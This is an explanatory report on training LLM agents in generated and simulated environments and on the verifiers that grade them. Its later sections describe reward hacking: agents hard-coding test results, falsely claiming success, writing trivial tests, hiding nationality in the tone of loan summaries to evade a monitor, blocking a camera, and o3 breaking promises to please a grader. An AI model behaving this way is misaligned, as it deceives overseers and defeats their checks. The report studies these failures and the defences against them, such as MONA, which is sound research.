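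The full method also involves more training, which could explain part of its lead, so one experiment controlled for this. Before practising in ALFWorld, the smaller model trained in ScienceWorld for the same number of steps on either reached states or ordinary tasks. It ended at 89.4% after the reached states and 86.9% after the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.1% without any ScienceWorld training. Training on reached states therefore seems to help beyond the effect of extra practice, at least between two text simulators with similar rules.

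State2State mainly reduces the practice needed on tasks that people wrote. The saving in computation is less clear. In ScienceWorld, the prepared model needed about 50 steps of ordinary practice to reach a score that the unprepared one reached after about 150. With the 80 preparatory steps included, the prepared model's total was about 130, and the preparatory steps used more computation than ordinary ones because they included the discarded groups.

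It doesn't make demonstrations useless either. Lei and colleagues tested several kinds of preparation for the 4-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld, using 200 demonstrations from Qwen-Plus:

| Preparation | Success after ordinary practice |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| State2State | 55.5% |
| Demonstrations | 58.4% |
| State2State, then demonstrations | 60.5% |
| Demonstrations, then State2State | 65.9% |

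Training on the 200 demonstrations helped slightly more than training on thousands of reached states, and combining the two helped most. Imitation in the second stage may overwrite some of what the agent learned in the first, which would explain why the order matters. The best combination also used a longer State2State stage of up to 150 steps.

Random exploration did better than exploration by Qwen-Plus, with final scores of 55.5% and 52.6%. Lei and colleagues suggest that a language model explores states that resemble human tasks and misses others. Yet their own sampling in ALFWorld favours cleaning, heating and cooling, which many of ALFWorld's test tasks require. People therefore influenced which kinds of goal were common, even though no person wrote the individual goals.

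The method's main restriction is that developers must be able to return to a starting state and repeat the same actions with the same results. Text simulators allow this, but a live online shop may change its stock or show a different advertisement, and then the target never appears again. Lei and colleagues also tried the method on phone apps, where it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 27.5% to 30.8%, or about four more of the 117 test tasks.

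### Environments written as programs

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), divides automatically built environments into those that run on explicit rules, usually code, and those in which a neural network produces the observations.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, built 1,978 environments of the first type, with 19,822 tools in total. They took themes from tool documentation, companies' product plans and descriptions of services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. For each theme, an agent searched the web and assembled a database. A second agent then wrote programs that read or change the database, and tests for each program.

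A tool stays in the environment if it runs and passes more than half of its tests. This is a loose standard, since a tool that fails four tests out of ten stays. The same agent writes the tool and its tests, so it could make the same mistake in both.

The system creates tasks in two ways. In the first, it links tools whose outputs can serve as inputs to others, takes a random walk through the links, runs the resulting sequence of tools and writes a request that the sequence would answer. For a flight service, the sequence might check for seats, make a booking and update a calendar. In the second, a model writes a request and a program that solves it, and the program can include loops and conditions. A test agent then attempts each task five times, and the system keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. This guards against impossible tasks but also discards solvable ones that are too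 hard for the test agent. The terminal-task generator could keep such tasks because it only required the reference solution to pass.

Dong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on four groups of tasks as they increased the number of training environments. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the improvement came with the first 500. The starting scores are those of the released Qwen3-8B, so the total includes any gain from training the model to imitate 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. After this imitation stage, the agent practised 5,000 tasks with GRPO.

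In later rounds, the new tasks target the agent's weaknesses. A diagnostic agent reads the failed attempts, identifies the environments where failures are common, and writes guidelines for more tasks in those environments. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on multi-turn and single-turn tool use in the BFCL V4 benchmark from 52.4% to 54.9% after one round and 55.8% after two.

A program responds the same way to the same action, and developers can inspect it when something seems wrong. But it contains only what its author thought to include. In *Agent-World*, people contributed the themes indirectly, through the real services and documents that the system started from, and the data came from the web.

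### Environments that a language model simulates

Developers can have a language model predict how an environment would respond to an agent's actions instead of programming the environment themselves. UI-Simulator does this for websites and phone apps. If the agent types "sneakers" into a search box, GPT-4o-mini predicts that a page of search results will appear, describes its contents, then converts the description into a list of elements with positions on the screen. Simple rules handle predictable actions such as scrolling. The teacher explores these invented pages as described earlier, and the student imitates it.

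Without any training data from the test websites, the student solved 6.3% of WebArena tasks, about the same as with OS-Genesis's data. In AndroidWorld, a different student's success rate rose from 0% to 8.6%. When the simulator could also use a small collection of real screens, the success rates were 6.4% on WebArena and 12.9% on AndroidWorld.

More surprisingly, the same procedure gave only 4.3% on the real WebArena sites. Wang and colleagues explain that exploration on real sites often reaches a dead end, such as a search with no results or an account page that requires a login. The simulated shop can stock whatever the agent looks for, which produces more complete demonstrations but may also leave the student with little practice at handling an empty results page.

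*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system that uses a simulator for reinforcement learning. A language model receives the task, the history, the agent's latest action and a few similar recorded steps. It reasons about the action's consequences, then writes the next observation and assigns the reward. The observations are simplified text, such as a list of products without the web page's code.

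DreamGym also writes new tasks by varying old ones. It chooses tasks on which the agent's results vary most, measured by

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average over $n$ attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1, this equals $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. It is highest when half the attempts succeed, and zero when all of them or none do, which are the cases where GRPO learns nothing.

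The table shows success rates in percent for GRPO. In the last row, the agent trains in the simulator first and then briefly in the real environment. "Real steps" counts the agent's own practice.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
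| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 12.7 |
| DreamGym, then real | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 11.2 |

Simulated practice roughly matched real practice in WebShop and fell short of it in ALFWorld. When a short stage of real practice followed the simulated practice, both models did better than with 80,000 real steps alone. The WebArena-Lite gains are modest in absolute terms, since 9.1% is 15 tasks out of 165. Chen and colleagues mention WebArena-Lite success rates above 30% in their text, but their results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in the simulator.

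The count of zero real steps also excludes the data used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues trained it on recorded trajectories from the real environments, along with a language model's explanations of why each action had its result. On WebShop, 10,000 recorded steps were enough for agents to exceed 50%. Developers can reuse these recordings for many rounds of simulated practice, so agents do need fewer real steps, but someone must first operate the real environment to make the recordings.

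### What goes wrong when the simulator is inaccurate

A simulator can err either by returning an observation that the real environment would not, or by rewarding an attempt that failed.

Suppose the rewards are correct, but at each step the simulator's probabilities for the next observation differ from the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event). Over $T$ steps, a simulated attempt and a real one can then be matched so that they stay identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For any policy $\pi$, the success rates therefore satisfy

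$$|\mathcal{J}_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \mathcal{J}(\pi)| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon.$$

Applying this to the agent before and after training gives

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{J}(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \mathcal{J}_{\text{sim}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{J}_{\text{sim}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - 2T\varepsilon.$$

With 15 steps and an error of 1% per step, a simulated gain must exceed 30 percentage points to guarantee any real improvement. This is a worst case, and many errors are harmless, such as a wrong price on a product the agent ignores. Chen and colleagues derive a related guarantee for updates that keep the new policy close to the old one.

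The simulator's error rate also must not rise in the situations the new policy reaches. As the agent changes, it may encounter situations unlike the recordings the simulator learned from. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because simulator errors that make the task easier earn the agent more reward, so training steers the agent towards them. In the earlier kitchen example, a simulator that assumed Quick Heat always works would teach the agent to press a button that does nothing in kitchen B.

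Chen and colleagues tested their simulator with either the history or the reasoning step removed. Its pages became less consistent and drifted off topic without the history. Removing the reasoning step led to more invented facts and lowered the trained agent's success from 63.9% to 55.8% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena-Lite. GPT-4o rated the consistency and accuracy of the simulated pages, which is a weaker test than comparing each page with the real website's response to the same action.

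Dong and colleagues, who prefer programs to simulators, report results for Simulator-8B, an agent trained with a different language-model simulator. It scored 31.8% on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, ahead of Qwen3-8B's 26.2%, but only 23.9% on BFCL V4, where Qwen3-8B scored 40.4%. Its training also differed in other ways, so the simulator may not have caused these results. According to a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, researchers have established methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its realism, variety or difficulty.

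For UI-Simulator, people supplied the example predictions in the prompts and the rules for scrolling. DreamGym needed recorded interactions and an initial set of tasks. In both cases, a short period of practice in the real environment is the best protection against a simulator's mistakes, but this again requires a safe place to practise and a verifier.

### DeepSeek's production pipeline

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used such methods to train a model it released. The company kept its usual sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and focused on generating tasks and environments. It attributes essentially all the gains from these stages to better data and environments.

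DeepSeek treats a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and checks whether the task is difficult enough and whether the three parts agree. It also trains the model to write better tasks, using difficulty and correctness as rewards.

For office work, the pipeline starts with interactions and feedback volunteered by employees and outside partners who use the model. It builds imitations of the business software that appears in these records, including its input formats and restrictions. It also recreates situations in which the model failed, so that the next version can be trained on them.

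Coding tasks come from employees' and partners' sessions and from popular public code repositories. Several agents then divide the work:

1. One agent checks that the project runs in an isolated container and that a program can verify the result. It chooses a starting point in the project's history, designs a change and lists what to test. Some tests must fail before the change and pass afterwards, while others must pass throughout, to show that the change broke nothing.
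2. A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes traces of the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reads the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to pass without doing the work.
5. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it or adjusts the difficulty, and the task goes through verification again.

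The third step gives the inspector evidence that the task's author did not have. For example, if every agent fails the same test, the description may have left out a requirement. DeepSeek also repeats the inspection whenever a later training run uses the task, because stronger agents may expose faults that earlier ones did not.

The report doesn't give the rate of faulty tasks before or after inspection, so it is hard to judge how well the agents catch each other's errors. Performance on several coding benchmarks kept rising as DeepSeek extended reinforcement learning on these tasks, which suggests the faults were not severe enough to stop progress. Running the environments also took a lot of engineering work, with millions of isolated containers active at once.

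People no longer write each task in this pipeline, but the tasks are still based on work that people do. Programmers wrote the public repositories. Employees and partners decide what to ask the model for, and their reports of its mistakes help determine what the next model is trained on.

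## What checks the agent when no person supervises its steps

An agent that practises on generated tasks learns whatever its verifier rewards, and the verifier usually checks only the result. A demonstration also shows what the expert avoided doing. In a recording of a bug fix, for example, the programmer changes the faulty code but leaves the project's tests alone and deletes nothing unrelated. An agent that imitates the recording picks up these limits even though nobody wrote them down.

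An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so in the tomato task the agent earns the full reward even if it emptied the rest of the refrigerator onto the floor while looking. It may also earn the reward without doing the task. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program or playing down problems. Researchers call this reward hacking.

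Imitation also copies experts' faults, as it did with the software agents that learned to reread files in loops. If the expert is a model, those faults can include reward hacks. Suppose the expert solves 30% of its tasks honestly and tricks the verifier on another 1%. If the same verifier filters the demonstrations, one in 31 of those kept is a trick, so a student that copied them perfectly would cheat about 3% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the cheating rate keeps rising as training continues if the trick earns the reward more reliably than honest work does.

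### What different checks can detect

Most automatic checks fall into three types:

| Check | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based test | the final answer or state, against conditions written in advance | valid solutions that the author did not foresee, and damage that no condition mentions |
| Model judge | the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions, and often the final screen | false statements in the agent's reasoning, and small conditions in the instruction |
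| Learned step-level reward model | each step, given the history before it | mistakes unlike those in its training data, and harm that appears only later |

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of the first two in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 attempts by four language models at tasks from five web benchmarks, and six experts labelled the attempts as successes or failures. A second expert relabelled some of the attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

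In the table, precision is the share of approved attempts that the experts considered successful. Recall is the share of real successes that the check approved.

| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Judge from NNetNav, using Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

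The rules rejected nearly half of the real successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence failed.

The judges more often made the opposite mistake of approving failed attempts. One agent, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described this as a purchase. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the attempt.

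These errors can change which agent looks better. The experts found that GPT-4o solved 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL solved 33.3%. Their success rates were 25.6% and 29.5% under the rules, and 50.0% and 52.6% under the GPT-4o judge, so both checks wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

The side-effect results are the most relevant to how an agent reaches its goal. Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could cause unintended harm, such as buying extra products. Across tests with different inputs, GPT-4o mini missed between 24% and 68% of the real cases, and at most 7.2% of its warnings were correct. Newer models have replaced all of these judges and are probably more accurate, but a developer who relies on one to catch harmful steps should test that separately from how well it recognises success.

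### When a judge's mistakes matter

An inaccurate judge can still be a useful teacher. The published WebArena figures imply that the GPT-4o judge approved about 89% of the successful attempts and 24% of the failures. Call these rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If they stay constant, an agent whose true success rate is $\mathcal{J}(\pi)$ earns an average reward of

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{judge}}(\pi) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,\mathcal{J}(\pi).$$

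When $\alpha - \beta = 0.65$, a 10-point improvement in true success raises the judge's score by 6.5 points. The judge's errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction.

An agent can improve by imitating the attempts a judge approves, even if most of them failed. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 50, and the judge approves about 45 of the successes and 224 of the failures. An agent that copied the approved attempts perfectly would succeed 17% of the time, up from 5%.

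This reasoning fails when the agent can affect the judge's error rate. Suppose one agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts and admits its failures, so the judge approves 10% of those failures. Another succeeds in 30% but always reports success, and the judge approves 60% of its failures. If the judge approves 89% of real successes for both, the honest agent's average reward is 0.42 and the other agent's is 0.69. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the less capable agent. A developer can detect this by having people check new samples of approved attempts throughout training, since an initially accurate judge may not stay accurate.

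### Scoring each step

Process supervision, which grades each step of an attempt, can assess how the agent works as well as what it achieves. For example, a reviewer can penalise the agent for deleting an unrelated file even if it goes on to complete the task.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing step-level process supervision, in work on maths word problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) with studying it further. The main obstacle is the cost of having somebody read every step.

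Kaur and colleagues' automated substitute scores a step by how often the agent succeeds when it continues from there. With $K$ continuations $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K$, the estimated value of taking action $a_t$ after history $c_t$ is

$$\hat V(c_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(\tau_k).$$

Running eight continuations from each step of a 40-step attempt adds 320 partial attempts. If the true success rate from a step is 50%, the estimate still has a standard error of 18 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish that step from one with a 60% success rate. Developers can train a reward model on many such estimates and use it to score new steps without running continuations.

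Automated scores of this kind measure how much a step helps the agent earn the reward, not whether the step is acceptable. If switching off a failing test makes the verifier more likely to approve the final code, continuations from that step will have a high success rate and the step will get a high score. This kind of process supervision gives more detailed feedback than an outcome reward but misses the same problems.

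### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to earn. For example, an agent might weaken a test that it will later have to pass.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. At step $t$, the agent learns to maximise

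$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j\right],$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}.$$

The approval $r_t^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. The overseer can be a person, a model that predicts people's judgments, or a fixed rule.

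In one of the experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The following made-up scores show the temptation:

| Choice of tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total in ordinary training | What MONA counts when training the test-writing step |
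|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the code easier to pass. MONA gives the agent no reason to choose them, even though the overseer doesn't notice the difference. (It gives no reason to choose thorough tests either, unless the overseer rewards coverage.)

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for both methods and ten random seeds for each. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. It earned more reward during training than MONA's agent but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

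In the second experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The made-up data rewarded discrimination because nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to describe similar finances more or less favourably depending on where the applicant came from, and to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. MONA's agent reached roughly the best score possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect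 its performance.

The third experiment used an agent in a small grid instead of a language model. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the attempt when it detected the box going in. Agents trained to look far ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score by pushing both into the hole, while MONA's agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues then added noise to the approval, making it less accurate. With a lot of noise, the agent had to look a few steps ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of look-ahead lengths at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

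### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then scoring the summary by the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the frozen copy decide. Scoring a step by continuing from it has the same problem, so the kind of process supervision that takes the least effort is unsuitable for MONA. A person or a model has to judge each step on its merits.

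An agent trained with MONA is also unlikely to learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it, because no overseer would have approved it. The agent can still surpass one that only imitates, since an overseer may recognise a good plan without being able to carry it out.

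An agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could write code that passes the tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and MONA would reward that code. Developers therefore have to choose steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate reliably. The experiments with language models had only two steps per attempt, so they don't show how well approval works over the 50 steps of an ALFWorld chore or over a long software project.

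Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still find and fix most reward hacks. They intend it for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. Until such agents exist, its main practical use may be for properties that a developer can't let an agent violate even occasionally.

### Whether agents learn to aim at the grader

An agent can hack its reward just by learning that a certain shortcut works, even if it has no concept of being graded. A reward-seeking agent has a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such an agent could behave well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, and badly otherwise.

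Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe what the grader and users prefer but not how a model behaves, so the model can't copy its behavior from them.

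The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party wants the opposite. The measure of reward seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The difference is 1 if the model follows the grader completely and −1 if it follows the other party. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

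They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as the run went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed little.

Another experiment used a more serious conflict than one over style. The model had made its supervisor a promise, and breaking it would let the model finish the task.

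| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version therefore broke its promise most often when it believed that its developer wanted honesty. The 87% rate was also close to its rate before it had read any documents, so its belief about the grader mainly changed its behaviour when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

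Teaching gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also increased reward seeking, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 comparison on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase reward seeking but doesn't always, and the size of the effect may depend on the tasks and the amount of training.

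Developers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that it is acting to please a grader. On tests designed to bring out this behavior, the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

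### More varied training may favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one possible pressure, training variety, and arrives at the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

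If training reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times in one environment, a shortcut specific to that environment can be reinforced every time. If the same training is spread evenly over 100 environments, each local shortcut can be reinforced only about ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader checks can still be reinforced all 1,000 times.

This complicates the case for generating thousands of environments, which made agents more capable in the Agent-World experiments. However, training across many environments favours every strategy that works widely, including reading the instructions carefully and doing what they ask. Seeking reward and following instructions earn the same reward when the grader rewards exactly what the instructions require. Seeking reward has an advantage only when the grader can be satisfied in some other way, so verifier quality matters more as the variety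 of environments grows.

It is also unclear how far the habit of reward hacking spreads beyond the training tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model from synthetic documents, then trained it in the company's real programming environments. Learning to hack the reward led to strong and consistent misbehaviour in other settings. The paper's own experiment used reinforcement learning alone. That model learned some hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The two results suggest that a model's earlier training affects what it learns from a successful hack.

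Good behaviour learned in one field may also carry over to others. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial behaviour in health and found less reward hacking and deception in tests outside that field.

### Making the checks harder to exploit

Better verifiers, such as Zhou and colleagues' tests that have to reject examples of failure, remove many opportunities for reward hacking. Combining different checks also helps. If each of two checks approves 20% of failures and 90% of successes, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve lets through 4% of failures and 81% of successes. In practice, the errors of two judges that read the same agent's explanation won't be independent, because a false claim that misleads one may mislead the other. A better pair is a judge that reads the agent's reasoning and a program that inspects the final state directly.

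Adding every new check to the reward can teach the agent to evade the checks. The loan agent's reward included a monitor, and the agent learned to use nationality without triggering it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. Developers can instead keep some checks out of the reward and use them to find faulty tasks. For example, the separate programming tests revealed that the agent had written trivial tasks.

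People can do part of this work without supervising every step. If a hack appears in 1% of attempts, a reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, compared with about 1,700 hours to label every step in the software experiment described earlier. But the reviewer has to recognise the hack, and a slightly colder tone in a loan summary would be easy to miss in a single transcript. The researchers found the colder tone only by changing the applicant's nationality and comparing the results.
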